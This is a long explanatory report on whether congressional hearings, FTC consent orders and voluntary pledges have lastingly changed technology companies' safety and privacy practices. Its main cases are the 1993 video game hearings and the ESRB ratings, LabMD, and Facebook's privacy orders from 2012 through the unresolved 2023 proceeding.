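# Do Congressional Hearings and Consent Decrees Durably Change How Technology Companies Handle Safety?

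## How hearings, orders and pledges are meant to work

When a technology company's product harms people or leaks their data, American officials have three common tools for changing the company's behavior without passing a new law. A committee of Congress can call the company's executives to a public hearing. Senators held hearings on video games in 1993, and by 2025 Congress was holding them on AI chatbots. An agency or a state attorney general (a state's chief legal officer) can negotiate a consent order, a binding settlement in which the company accepts a list of duties, usually without admitting wrongdoing. Officials can also ask for a voluntary commitment, a public pledge that carries no legal penalty of its own.

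Hearings, orders and pledges all tend to produce announcements of reform. Whether the reforms last depends partly on what each tool can legally force a company to do, which is often less than news coverage suggests.

### What a hearing can and cannot do

A congressional committee can issue subpoenas, which are formal demands for testimony or documents. A witness who defies one risks prosecution for contempt of Congress, and lying to a committee is also a crime. Most executives come by invitation, knowing that the committee could subpoena them if they decline. At a hearing, the committee gets information on the public record, and its members can publicly threaten legislation.

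A congressional committee cannot fine a company, find it liable or order it to change a product. Creating a new legal duty takes a statute, which both chambers must pass and the president must normally sign. A hearing therefore has to work by influencing executives who fear for the company's reputation, legislators who might write a bill, and regulators who are watching.

An example of that last route began in 2007, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal enforcer against unfair or deceptive business practices, and the chief executive of Tiversa, a data security firm, both testified at a congressional hearing on file-sharing software. About two months later the agency and the firm began talking, and in 2009 Tiversa arranged for the FTC to receive a file of patient data from a small medical laboratory, LabMD. As Judge Tjoflat recounted in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*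 (2018), the FTC then brought a case against the laboratory. The FTC lost and changed how it writes its orders as a result.

Congress can also push regulators to do less. In 1978 the FTC tried to ban all advertising directed at children. In response, Congress refused to fund the agency, which shut it down for several days, and passed a law that stopped it from using its power over unfair practices to write rules on children's advertising. At a 2026 hearing with the FTC's leaders, Senator Ted Cruz argued for lighter settlements. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Lauds Success at FTC, Calls for Consent Decree Reform*, he said that reform could cut red tape, increase investment and prevent censorship.

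### Why a first offence usually costs nothing

The FTC's main power comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Congress thought it impossible to list every such practice in advance, so it left the FTC to identify them case by case.

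Breaking Section 5 carries no general fine. The FTC's (2025) overview of its powers, revised in July of that year, describes a few narrow routes to a civil penalty (a fine paid to the government) against a company not already under an order. The FTC can seek one if the company knowingly broke a formal trade rule, or if it had actual knowledge that the FTC had already condemned the same practice in a litigated case against someone else. It can also seek one under certain other statutes, including the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires parental consent before a company collects data from children under 13. An ordinary broken privacy promise fits none of these routes. State attorneys general enforce their own statutes, many of which allow penalties for a first violation.

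Once a consent order is final, the company owes a civil penalty for each violation of it, in an amount that a federal court sets. The first case therefore lets the FTC punish later violations of the order. Critics say this gives companies a free "bite at the apple", a phrase that appeared in a late 2018 commentary from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Roberts (2018) wrote in *Forcing Facebook to Behave* that companies get a pass on the first major violation and then quibble about the later ones. The quibbling can work because, according to the IAPP commentary, a second violation often falls outside the exact terms of the first settlement, so the FTC has to start again.

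The statute's maximum penalty of $10,000 per violation had risen with inflation to $41,484 by 2018, and each day of a continuing failure counts as a separate violation. A company that neglected a single duty for a year would therefore face at most about $15 million. If a court instead treated each of a million affected users as a separate violation, the maximum would exceed $41 billion. In *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (2018), the lawyer Megan Gray wrote that people overrated the threat, because a court first has to decide whether to count days or violations and may then choose any sum up to the maximum. The FTC also gives up control of these cases, since the Justice Department normally litigates them.

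Voluntary pledges have some legal force because the FTC can treat a broken public promise as deception. But here too, if the company is not already under an order, a successful case would likely lead to an order with no fine.

### What a twenty-year order contains

In most FTC settlements, the agency prepares a complaint, the company agrees to an order and waives its right to challenge it in court, and the public gets thirty days to comment before the commissioners decide whether to make the order final. The comments seem to matter little. The IAPP commentary found no evidence, as of 2018, that the FTC had ever adopted a privacy suggestion from a public comment.

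At the centre of a typical privacy or security order is a duty to run a "comprehensive" program for protecting data. Around it sit duties that let the FTC watch the program. Bridegan and Karman (2026), in *You Settled With the FTC; Now Comes a 20-Year Consent Decree*, describe the usual ones from the viewpoint of lawyers who advise companies:

- Every two years, an outside assessor reviews the program and reports on it. Companies generally regard this as the most expensive part.
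- A senior officer signs compliance reports under penalty of perjury, and the FTC can ask for more of them at any time.
- The company keeps specified records, in some orders for five years or longer.

The twenty-year default dates from 1995. It applies to orders the FTC issues itself; orders a federal court enters have no end date, according to Bloomberg Law's *The FTC’s 20-Year-Consent-Order Policy Is Burdensome and Unfair* (2026), an opinion piece in favor of changing the policy. An order can also last longer if the FTC sues over a violation. The order against LabMD, for instance, was to end in July 2036 or twenty years after the FTC's most recent lawsuit over a violation, whichever came later.

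Orders last twenty years by default, but either side can try to reopen one. The FTC can propose tougher terms and require the company to show why they should not apply, as it did with Meta, Facebook's parent. A company can ask for release, as X Corp., the owner of Twitter, did in 2026. It argued, among other things, that ending its order would protect free speech and help American leadership in AI. The FTC (2026) took public comments until July 2, with a vote of the commissioners to follow. In June, Swift and Vasant (2026), in *US FTC chairman may revamp 20-year antitrust, consumer protection orders*, reported that the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had told staff to examine whether the twenty-year default still made sense and had called it out of step with the rest of the government. The FTC had not formally changed anything when Bridegan and Karman wrote in August. A company that signs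 an order today can reasonably hope that later commissioners will shorten it, which probably weakens the incentive to rebuild anything for the long term.

### LabMD and the turn to specific duties

The case that grew out of the Tiversa file began with LimeWire, a file-sharing program that someone, presumably LabMD's billing manager, had installed on the manager's computer against company policy. The manager had set a folder of documents to be shared, and between July 2007 and May 2008 it held a 1,718-page file with the names, birth dates, Social Security numbers and laboratory test codes of 9,300 people. Tiversa copied the file, as anyone on the network could have.

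The FTC's 2013 complaint went well beyond LimeWire and alleged that LabMD's security as a whole was unreasonable. The agency's in-house judge dismissed the case because the FTC had not proved that the lapses caused, or were likely to cause, substantial injury. The commissioners reversed that decision in 2016 and ordered LabMD, which had by then stopped operating, to set up a "reasonably designed" security program.

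The appeals court threw out the order in June 2018. Judge Tjoflat assumed, for the sake of argument, that LabMD's carelessness had been an unfair practice, but he found the remedy too vague. A company that faces penalties of up to $41,484 a day for violating an order must be able to tell what the order requires, and penalties under an imprecise order might deny it due process. *Appeals Court Curbs FTC’s Enforcement of Security Standards* (2018), on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the court's objection that the order held LabMD to "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness". A narrow order telling LabMD to prevent employees from installing unauthorised programs might well have survived.

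LabMD had fought its case, so the ruling did not directly affect any settlement. But the law firm Debevoise quickly warned in *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018) that most of the FTC's existing consent orders on data security had similar wording, so the decision put their enforceability in doubt too. Companies had waived their right to appeal those orders when they signed, but the vague wording could still weaken the FTC's case when it asked a court for penalties.

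The FTC rewrote its order template. In a January 2020 post, its consumer protection director described seven orders from 2019, including one against the credit bureau Equifax, that kept the general program and added specific safeguards aimed at the failures in each complaint, such as yearly staff training, encryption, access controls and a system for installing software patches. The orders also required a yearly presentation to the board and a yearly certification by a senior officer. DFRLab's *“Reasonable” Cybersecurity in Forty-Seven Cases*, a think tank's review of FTC security cases from 2002 to 2024, also found that the wording hardly changed for most of two decades, whatever the company or the lapse, and became more specific after LabMD.

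Specific duties are easier to enforce, but they become outdated. A requirement to encrypt data or patch software addresses a failure that has just been found, and nobody drafting an order in 2019 could know which measures would be needed in 2039. Newer orders therefore mix general and specific terms, though the general terms are presumably still open to the objection that defeated the order against LabMD.

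### An assessment is not an audit

An order does little if nobody checks that it is followed, and the FTC has too few staff to do all the checking itself. When it reached its privacy settlements with Google and Facebook in 2011 and 2012, officials said outside auditors would make sure the companies kept their promises. One FTC official predicted that an audit might take six months.

The orders called for "assessments", which were less thorough than expected. Gray, who had worked at the FTC, read the public versions of these assessments in 2018. Her paper describes orders written before the 2019 changes, but it remains the clearest account of what went wrong with the older model.

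In an audit, as most people understand the word, an examiner tests a company against criteria set by someone else. Google and Facebook chose an attestation instead, in which management writes statements about its own program and picks the benchmarks, and the assessor looks for evidence that the statements are true. This can be circular, because management asserts that the program is reasonable and the assessor certifies it on the strength of that assertion. One expert Gray quotes gives the example of a rule requiring strong passwords. An assessor checks that the rule exists, while an auditor tries to set up an account with a weak password.

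Google's assessors checked seven points, including whether the company had a written privacy program, had staff working on it and adjusted it when the business changed. It is hard to imagine a large company failing such an assessment. The public version of Google's 2012 assessment was 22 pages long and covered everything from email to YouTube. The FTC alleged that Google had violated the order during the period assessed, but the legible text did not mention the matter.

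Gray worked from heavily redacted copies and called the paper a work in progress, so some of what she found missing may be in the redacted text. Her point about the method doesn't depend on the redactions, though. She argued that the FTC's privacy cases mostly came from things companies had overlooked, and a review based on management's own account will rarely find what management has overlooked.

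The company also pays the assessor, which adds to the problem. Gray suggested that the FTC could choose and direct assessors while companies continued to pay them. The FTC did not go that far in 2019, but under the newer orders it must approve each assessor again every two years and can refuse one who does poor work. Assessors must also cite evidence for their conclusions, including their own sampling, interviews and document reviews. Bridegan and Karman, who have no reason to favor the FTC, describe the current version as a substantive evaluation for which a checklist is not enough.

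### Telling whether a change lasted

A company can comply with an order on paper without making anyone safer, so it helps to ask three questions about any reform. Did the company's conduct change? Did the change address the harm that prompted the reform? Did it outlast the public attention, the monitoring or the order?

The LabMD case shows why the second question matters. The file leaked even though the laboratory had real measures in place, including a compliance program, staff training, firewalls, security inspections and a policy against programs like LimeWire.

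The third question is the hardest to answer for the best-known orders. Google's dates from 2011 and Facebook's from 2012, so with a twenty-year term neither would expire before 2031. For companies like these, observers can so far see only whether a reform lasted after news coverage faded.

Even good records can't show what a company would have done without the hearing or the order. The IAPP commentary raised the possibility that an order merely confirms what a company already does. Other pressures also arrive at the same time. In the cover letter to its first FTC assessment, Facebook said its privacy work had received a "substantial boost" from a review by Ireland's data protection regulator in 2011 and 2012, the same years as the FTC settlement. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from each regulator.

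Enforcing an order also depends on detecting violations. Breaches tend to become public, but Gray observed that misuse of data inside a company often never does, and a company under order has little reason to disclose it. A firm that sold clean-up services found the LabMD file by searching for such files. A decade without reported violations may mean that a company behaved well or that nobody checked.

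Companies under order face more scrutiny, which distorts comparisons in the opposite direction. They have assessors, they file sworn reports, and an agency is entitled to question them. According to the FTC's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Proposed Changes to the 2020 Privacy Order*, Meta's assessor had identified gaps in its privacy program, and the FTC used them in alleging that the company had broken its order. A rival with the same gaps and no assessor would have had a clean record. Counts of violations are therefore weak evidence by themselves. Changes that outsiders can check, such as a product's default settings before and after a settlement, deserve more weight.

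## The 1993 video game hearings and the ratings system that followed

The Senate hearings on video games in 1993 and 1994 are probably the best candidate for hearings that permanently changed an industry. Under pressure from them, the games industry built a ratings system, and outsiders have checked this reform unusually well. Between 2000 and 2012, the FTC sent teenagers into stores nine times to see whether they could buy games rated for players 17 and over.

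### What the senators wanted

On December 9, 1993, Senators Joseph Lieberman and Herbert Kohl held a joint hearing on violent games. They showed clips from *Mortal Kombat*, a fighting game in which the winner could rip out the loser's heart, and *Night Trap*, in which hooded attackers hunt young women in a sorority house. According to *The Ratings Game, Part 2* (2021), an edited transcript of the hearing, Lieberman called a rating system "the very least" the industry could do and would have preferred companies to drop the worst games.

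Lieberman asked who would assign any ratings and whether every manufacturer would take part. He did not want companies to use a violent rating as a selling point. He also wanted manufacturers to penalize stores that sold games to children below the rated age.

Sega had already introduced its own ratings shortly before releasing *Mortal Kombat* that September, and California's attorney general was also pressing game companies. On the day of the hearing, a coalition of more than 100 companies announced that it would develop a common rating system. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Video Game Executives Aren’t Kidding Around With Ratings System* (1993), the companies hoped to prevent a mandatory federal one. Kohl told them, "If you don't do something about the problem, we will."

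He and Lieberman introduced a bill two months later. The U.S. Senate's *Video Game Rating Act of 1994* would have had the president appoint a five-member commission to spend a year helping the industry develop voluntary standards. After that year the commission could have written binding rules. The bill would also have exempted the companies from antitrust law so that competitors could meet and agree on guidelines. The threat was fairly mild, because the commission could have required only information about a game's content, and stores could still have sold any game to any child. The commission would also have closed by the end of 1996.

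At a second hearing, on March 4, 1994, the industry promised to have ratings in place by Christmas. The Los Angeles Times' *Video Game Industry Vows to Develop Rating System* (1994) reported that Wal-Mart, Toys R Us and the game chain Babbage's said they would not stock unrated games that season. In July the industry's new trade association presented its plan at a third hearing. Lieberman called the day a turning point. He said the senators would drop their bill once the ratings began, according to Supermarket News' *Rating system gets 2 senators votes*. The Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) opened on September 16, 1994, nine months after the first hearing, and Congress never passed the bill.

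### How a rating reaches the store counter

No federal law requires games to carry a rating, but large retailers refused to stock unrated games. Console makers also gave publishers a reason to get ratings. Riley Russell, who moved from Sega to Sony in those years, said in *Part 4* of an oral history commissioned by the ESRB (Harris, 2020) that Sony required an ESRB rating for every PlayStation game. That requirement also helped the ESRB compete with a rival board for computer games, which relied on publishers to rate their own games.

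For a game sold in a box, the process now works as follows, according to the ESRB's *Ratings Process* and, for the stores, the FTC's *Marketing Violent Entertainment to Children* (2009):

1. The publisher fills in a questionnaire and sends a video that includes the game's most extreme content. It must also disclose relevant material that is on the disc but locked away from players.
2. At least three trained raters watch the video and recommend a rating, such as T (Teen, 13 and over) or M (Mature, 17 and over), along with short descriptions of the content. The ESRB then reviews their recommendation.
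3. The publisher accepts the rating or changes the game and submits it again.
4. Stores that have adopted the policy refuse to sell M-rated games to under-17s without a parent's permission. By 2009, seven of the eight large retailers that the FTC examined had registers that prompted the cashier to ask for photo identification.
5. After release, the ESRB may play the game to check what the publisher disclosed. It can fine a publisher up to $1 million for leaving something out.

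The ESRB built much of this after 1994. It introduced its system of fines and other sanctions in 2000, according to the ESRB's *Our History*. It set the maximum fine at $1 million in 2006, the year after a hacker found hidden sex scenes on the disc of *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*.

The sanctions apply to publishers, who sign contracts with the ESRB. Stores take part voluntarily and face few of the penalties that Lieberman wanted for them. Under the ESRB's *ERC Code* (2019), a participating store that wrongly sells an M-rated game to a child must at least offer a refund or an exchange.

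### Nine rounds of undercover shopping

After the 1999 shootings at Columbine High School, the FTC investigated how companies sold violent entertainment to children. Its findings justified Lieberman's worry about marketing. Of the 118 games rated M for violence that it examined, companies had aimed 83 at under-17s (FTC, 2000). The marketing plans for 60 of those 83 games expressly listed under-17s in the target audience.

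The FTC also tested the stores in its *Mystery Shopper Survey and Parent-Child Survey*. A contractor recruited 13- to 16-year-olds, whose parents drove them to a store but took no part in the purchase. Each teenager tried to buy an M-rated game, a music recording with a warning label and a ticket to an R-rated film, and sent in receipts as proof. They bought the game in 85% of attempts. Clerks asked their age only 15% of the time, and even the 13-year-olds succeeded at 76% of game stores.

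Later rounds used the same age group but a different mix of stores. The early rounds included small retailers. The game results in the FTC's *Undercover Shoppers Find It Increasingly Difficult for Children to Buy M-Rated Games* (2008) cover eight chains, and those from the winter of 2010–11 cover six.

| When | Where the teenagers tried | Able to buy an M-rated game | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
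| May–July 2000 | 380 attempts, with shoppers from 46 states and Washington, D.C. | 85% | FTC, 2000 |
| 2001 | Repeat of the 2000 test | 78% | FTC, 2003 |
| 2003 | 899 stores and theaters in 39 states, for all products | 69% | FTC, 2003 |
| October 2005–January 2006 | 406 game stores in 43 states | 42% | FTC, 2006 |
| 2006 | Stores and theaters, for all products | 42% | FTC, 2009 |
| 2008 | 253 attempts at eight chains | 20% | FTC, 2008 |
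| 2009 | Major game retailers | 20% | FTC, 2009 |
| November 2010–January 2011 | 278 attempts at six chains | 13% | FTC, 2011 |
| April–June 2012 | National and regional chains | 13% | FTC, 2013 |

The change in the mix of stores matters because, in the 2005–06 round, local and regional sellers sold the game to 63% of the teenagers, while national sellers sold it to only 35%. The final 13% describes big chains, so small stores may have remained much laxer. But sales also fell when only large chains are compared. In 2000 the largest game retailers sold to 88% of the teenagers, a higher rate than the rest. The rate for large chains then fell to 35% in 2005–06, 20% in 2008 and 13% in the last two rounds.

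Marketing improved as well. By 2009 the FTC found no sign that companies were specifically targeting teenagers with M-rated games, and it judged the games industry's code stronger than those of the other two entertainment industries it monitored.

### Who gets the credit

The hearings were a major reason the ESRB was created. Some kind of rating would probably have come anyway, since Sega already had one and at least one other game executive said in 1993 that increasing realism would make ratings necessary. But Sega and Nintendo were bitter rivals who attacked each other in front of the senators, and they seem unlikely to have agreed on a common system within a year without the threat of a bill.

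The hearings had much less effect on stores' sales to teenagers. In 2000, six years after Wal-Mart, Toys R Us and Babbage's made their pledge to the senators, they were among the large retailers that together sold to 88% of the teenagers. They had promised to stock rated games and help customers understand the ratings, which is easier than refusing to sell to teenagers. The threat behind the pledge also faded soon after the ratings began. Don James of Nintendo told Harris that it "slowly sort of just ebbed away". Congress returned to violent entertainment after Columbine, and a Senate committee held a hearing on the marketing of violent films to children in September 2000, the month the FTC published its first results.

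The people involved disagree about why the stores improved. In *Statement of Chairman Leibowitz on the Commission's Sixth Follow-up Report*, the FTC's chairman credited "the Commission's urging". Patricia Vance, who became the ESRB's president in 2002, credited the retail council that the ESRB and large chains set up in 2006, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *The ESRB*. Council members agree to undercover audits twice a year. Vance also called the FTC's early results "a pretty strong wake-up call" in Axios' *Video game ratings chief reflects on her wild, 20-year ride* (2022).

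The retail council can't have caused the largest drop, from 69% to 42%, because the FTC had finished measuring it by January 2006. The council may well have contributed to the later fall to 20%.

The FTC's testing alone doesn't explain the results either, because it covered films and music at the same time, often in the same stores. In 2008 Best Buy turned away 80% of the teenagers who tried to buy an M-rated game but only 38% of those who tried to buy an R-rated DVD. In 2012 Target refused all 37 teenagers who tried to buy a game but sold R-rated DVDs to 51% of those who tried to buy one. Music sales suggest even more strongly that a hearing and a label aren't enough. Record companies had faced a Senate hearing in 1985 and adopted a warning label, yet in 2009 stores sold labeled recordings to 72% of the FTC's shoppers.

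Game retailers also faced a new threat of legislation. When the 42% figure came out, state and federal lawmakers were pushing to ban sales of violent games to minors, the Los Angeles Times' *Survey* reported. A Senate bill from December 2005 would have fined stores for such sales. Vance had testified to Congress three times by 2006, according to Axios. Most plausibly, the hearings led to a rule, the FTC showed publicly that stores were ignoring it, and the prospect of fines gave the chains a reason to act. Nobody ran a controlled test, so how much each contributed remains a guess.

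The threat of a sales ban largely disappeared in June 2011, when the Supreme Court ruled that the First Amendment protects video games and that states could not restrict sales of violent ones to minors. A year later the chains were still turning away 87% of the teenagers. This is the best evidence that the change had become routine, and leaving a register prompt switched on takes little effort.

The 2012 round appears to have been the FTC's last. Since then, most of the evidence on store sales has come from the ESRB's own audits. In its 2019 code, the ESRB said it would publish the results only in combined, anonymous form. *UPDATE Fall 2019*, an article by an ESRB employee (Jay, 2019), reported that enforcement remained high among the council's members, then Amazon, Best Buy, GameStop, Target and Walmart. In 2026 the ESRB was still citing the FTC's 87% figure from 2012. It also cited a 2025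 survey in which 83% of parents whose children play games knew of its ratings. In the FTC's 2000 survey, 61% of parents knew that games had a rating system, though the two surveys may have asked the question differently.

### Chat, spending and downloads

Online stores have no cashier to check a buyer's age. In 2009 the FTC found that all six retail websites it examined would let someone buy an M-rated game with a gift card, which a child could buy with cash. The ESRB had not rated most mobile games.

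The ESRB has since extended its ratings to downloads through an international system, which Google's app store adopted in 2015 and Sony's PlayStation store in 2018. The developer answers a questionnaire, and the system assigns a rating automatically. The ESRB can test the game afterward and correct the rating. Whether a child can get the game then depends mostly on parental controls.

Online games also brought risks that the senators had barely considered in 1993, such as strangers talking to children and children spending money inside a game. In response, the ESRB began labeling boxed games that offer in-game purchases in 2018. In 2020 it added a label for purchases with random contents, including loot boxes, which are bundles of virtual items whose contents players learn only after paying. The labels warn parents about these features but don't require companies to change them.

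The FTC went further in two cases. In December 2022 Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, agreed to pay $520 million. This included a $275 million penalty under COPPA, the children's privacy law, and $245 million in refunds to players Epic had allegedly tricked into unwanted purchases. The FTC alleged that *Fortnite* had voice and text chat on by default, which exposed children and teenagers to bullying and harassment by strangers, and that Epic employees had urged the company to change this as early as 2017. The settlement requires Epic to keep chat off for minors unless a parent or a teenage player turns it on.

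The second case concerned *Genshin Impact*, a game that sells characters and equipment through loot boxes. In January 2025 its distributor, Cognosphere, agreed to pay $20 million to settle allegations that it had collected children's data without parental consent and misled players about the cost and odds of winning rare prizes. The order bars the company from selling loot boxes to players under 16 without a parent's consent and requires it to disclose the odds.

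Both games are free to download and carry a Teen rating, so a store's rule on M-rated games would not have kept a 13-year-old from playing either one. The FTC's orders changed features that the ratings only describe. But each order binds only one company, so a competitor with similar loot boxes does not have to follow it.

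## Facebook's privacy orders, 2012 to 2026

Facebook has been under an FTC privacy order since 2012 and a stricter one since 2020, and the FTC has accused it of breaking both. The first accusation followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal and ended in a $5 billion penalty. The second, made in 2023, was still before the courts in late 2026. By then a New Mexico judge had separately ordered the company, renamed Meta in 2021, to pay $25 billion for misleading the public about matters including its handling of users' data.

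### Friends' data under the 2012 order

The 2012 order settled charges that Facebook had broken its privacy promises. The FTC alleged that Facebook shared users' information with the developers of outside apps even when users had limited it to a chosen audience. It also alleged that photos and videos stayed accessible after people deleted their accounts, and that a site redesign had made public some information that users might have marked private.

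Facebook paid no fine. The FTC's *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order*, which the agency issued in May 2023, lists the main duties the company accepted in 2012:

- It could not misrepresent how private or secure people's information was, or how much of it outsiders could get.
- It needed users' express consent before sharing their information well beyond what their settings allowed.
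- It had to stop anyone from accessing a person's information more than 30 days after that person deleted the account.
- It had to run a comprehensive privacy program and have an outside assessor review it.

The trouble arose because a Facebook app's developer could often collect information about the friends of anyone who installed it, even friends who had never used the app. Limiting a post to friends did not prevent this, because the control for friends' apps was on a different page. Facebook's main privacy page had carried a warning about this, but according to the FTC's 2019 complaint, the company removed the warning about four months after the order became final.

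In 2014 Facebook announced that apps would lose access to friends' data, and gave existing apps a year to adjust. The complaint alleged that dozens of favored developers kept their access for longer, some until June 2018.

PwC, the accounting firm Facebook hired to assess its privacy program, reported on the two years ending in February 2017. Using the attestation method that Gray criticized, it concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were effective enough to give reasonable assurance that users' information was protected. In December 2015, during the period PwC reviewed, Facebook had learned from journalists that a developer had passed data on Facebook users to a political consulting firm. PwC either did not notice this or did not treat it as a failure of the program.

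### Cambridge Analytica and Zuckerberg's testimony

The developer was Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at the University of Cambridge who had built a personality quiz on Facebook. About 300,000 people installed it, and through their friends it collected data from roughly 87 million profiles (ABC News, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, 2026), an average of almost 300 per installation. The data went to Cambridge Analytica, whose clients included Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign.

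In 2015 Facebook told Kogan and the firm to delete the data and accepted their word that they had. It did not tell the people affected. In March 2018 newspapers reported that copies still existed, and within days the FTC confirmed that it was investigating.

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified to the Senate on April 10, 2018, and to the House the next day. He maintained that the company had complied with the 2012 order. When a House member asked whether that settlement had included a financial penalty, he said he could not remember.

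He also promised that Facebook would investigate every app that had been able to collect large amounts of data before the 2014 change, ban any developer that had misused that data, and tell everyone affected. Facebook would also cut off apps' access to the data of anyone who had not used them for three months.

Facebook carried out a large investigation. By September 2019 it said it had suspended tens of thousands of apps, linked to about 400 developers, many of them because the developer had not answered its questions. But Hendricks (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*, reported a New Mexico judge's finding that Facebook had notified people about only two apps out of thousands. Apps tied to misuse had reached the data of at least 1.1 million people in that state alone.

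The three-month limit failed as well. Facebook announced it on or about April 11, the second day of Zuckerberg's testimony. According to the FTC, some apps kept receiving data about inactive users from the day the limit launched until June 2020.

The hearings had not led to a general privacy law when the FTC settled its case in 2019. They also did not prompt the FTC's investigation, which was already under way. They did put specific statements on the public record. The New Mexico jury later found that some of the company's statements about its investigation of app developers were willfully misleading, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*.

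### The $5 billion settlement

In July 2019 the Justice Department sued Facebook on the FTC's behalf and filed a settlement at the same time. The complaint alleged that Facebook had broken the 2012 order by deceiving users about their control over their data and about what data outsiders could get, and by failing to run a reasonable privacy program. It also alleged that Facebook had collected phone numbers for a security feature and used them for advertising without saying so.

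Facebook admitted nothing and agreed to pay $5 billion, by far the largest privacy penalty at that time. A new order, in force from April 27, 2020, made several changes to how the company had to manage privacy:

- Independent directors had to form a privacy committee of the board, whose members Zuckerberg could not remove on his own.
- Zuckerberg and designated compliance officers had to certify every quarter that the privacy program met the order's terms. A false certification could bring civil or criminal penalties.
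- Before launching any new or modified product, staff had to review its privacy risks and record how they would reduce them.
- Facebook had to monitor outside apps more strictly and act against developers who broke its rules.
- A new assessor had to review the program under the stricter rules for assessments that the FTC introduced in 2019.

The company also had to report any incident that compromised the data of 500 or more users. In return, the government released all claims that Facebook, its officers or its directors had violated the 2012 order before June 12, 2019. It also released any other consumer protection claims under Section 5 that the FTC knew of by then. No court decided whether Facebook had violated the 2012 order.

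The commissioners approved the deal three to two. The majority argued that the FTC would probably have won much less at trial, and only after years of delay. They calculated that the penalty equaled about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue and 23% of its profit.

Both dissenters thought the order did not address the cause of the violations. Rohit Chopra argued that Facebook made its money from advertising based on personal data, so it would always have a reason to collect more. The order let Facebook collect as much data as it wanted for that purpose, provided the company documented its decisions. Rebecca Slaughter would have taken Facebook and Zuckerberg to court. She also objected to the broad release from liability, which covered conduct that the public knew nothing about.

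Investors seem to have agreed that the business was safe, since Facebook's share price rose on the day newspapers first reported the $5 billion figure. The protection for executives caused a different dispute, in which shareholders sued the directors over the company's data practices and the FTC settlement. The two sides reached a deal in July 2025, one day after the trial began, and a court approved it in April 2026, according to Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note in its quarterly accounts.

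### What Meta built afterward

Meta said in January 2025 that it had spent more than $8 billion on privacy since 2019. By its own account, the number of people working mainly on privacy grew from a few hundred to more than 3,000. These figures are large, but they measure effort rather than results, and Meta has an interest in publishing them.

The first report from the new assessor, the consulting firm Protiviti, covered the new program's first six months, from October 25, 2020, to April 22, 2021. Protiviti found that the key foundations were in place but that there were gaps and weaknesses, and it concluded that "substantial additional work" and further investment were necessary. PwC had never been so critical in public, which suggests that the rewritten assessment rules worked better than the old ones.

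In one publicly visible change, Facebook shut down its face recognition system for photos in November 2021 and said it would delete the face data of more than a billion people. This went further than the order, which only restricted how the company used the technology. Meta partly reversed the change in 2024, when it began using face recognition to detect scam advertisements that used celebrities' faces and to help people recover their accounts.

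The product reviews are changing too. NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to let AI handle up to 90% of its risk assessments, which until then had depended largely on human reviewers. Meta said that people would still judge new and complicated cases. Automation might make the reviews more consistent, but it might also make them a formality. The order requires a review of each product but leaves much of the method to the company, so Meta can change the reviews substantially without violating the order.

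### The second accusation

On May 3, 2023, the FTC proposed to tighten the 2020 order and told Meta to show why the agency should not do so. The FTC said it had "reason to believe" that Meta had violated both orders, which is the standard for opening a case. The agency did not ask for a new penalty and has never reached a final decision on the charges.

One charge concerned the three-month limit that Facebook had announced during the 2018 hearings. Facebook itself disclosed its failure to apply the limit in July 2020 and estimated that 5,000 developers had received data they should not have. The sharing began in April 2018, so about two years of it fell under the 2012 order and about two months under the 2020 order.

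Another concerned Messenger Kids, an app for children under 13. Facebook told parents that their children could talk only to contacts the parents had approved. Three coding errors made this untrue in some cases:

- From June 2018 to July 2019, the Android version did not check whether everyone in certain new group chats had approval to talk to everyone else.
- From November 2018 to January 2019, some users of the ordinary Messenger app could add unapproved people to a child's video call.
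- A similar fault in video calls appeared in May 2019 and lasted until July.

All of this happened before the 2020 order took effect, and most of it before the June 2019 cutoff in the release. The FTC alleged that the conduct violated the 2012 order and COPPA.

Only the charge based on Protiviti's report was wholly about the new program. The FTC argued that the number of gaps and the seriousness of the worst ones meant Meta had failed to set up an effective program. It added that some problems involved outside developers, the same area that had led to the 2019 case. The public version of the document redacts nearly all the details, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the gaps were.

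The FTC wanted much stronger terms. Meta would be allowed to use data from people under 18 only to provide and secure its services. It could not use the data for advertising or to improve its own algorithms, even after those users became adults. Meta also could not launch any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy program had no material gaps. These terms would restrict Meta's business model, as Chopra had wanted in 2019. But Alvaro Bedoya, one of the three commissioners who voted to open the proceeding, doubted that the alleged violations were closely enough connected to the ban on using minors' data.

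Meta (2024) responded the following April with a 179-page filing. It described the Messenger Kids and three-month failures as coding errors that it had found and reported itself, and denied that they violated any order. It also said that the FTC already knew about the Messenger Kids errors when the 2020 order took effect, so they could not count as a change in circumstances. In response to Protiviti's report, Meta argued that a program with gaps can still be effective. It complained that the FTC, after nearly a year of silence, had acted just before reviewing the first full assessment.

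Meta's argument about the assessment is reasonable. An assessor who examines a program six months after it starts ought to find problems, and a report that listed none would look like PwC's. If the FTC treats every reported gap as a violation, companies will prefer assessors who report fewer. Meta made this point when it warned that misuse of the assessment would harm the agency's later efforts. But assessments achieve little if the FTC can't act on their findings.

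The coding errors are harder for Meta to dismiss. They were probably accidental, and the company reported them. But Facebook had promised the three-month limit during a scandal over app developers, when it was already under an order about them, and it took more than two years to notice that the limit did not fully work. A privacy program that tested whether such limits worked would probably have caught the problem sooner.

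### Who can change the order

More than three years later, nobody had ruled on any of these charges, because Meta and the government were still arguing over who had the authority to change the order.

Meta argues that only the court can change the privacy duties in the 2019 settlement, because of the settlement's unusual form. Judge Timothy Kelly, of the federal court in Washington, D.C., approved a court order that contained the $5 billion penalty. The privacy duties were in a separate document, Attachment A, which the FTC then issued as its own order. The FTC Act allows the agency to reopen its own orders when circumstances change or the public interest requires it, but Meta contends that Attachment A is part of the court's judgment.

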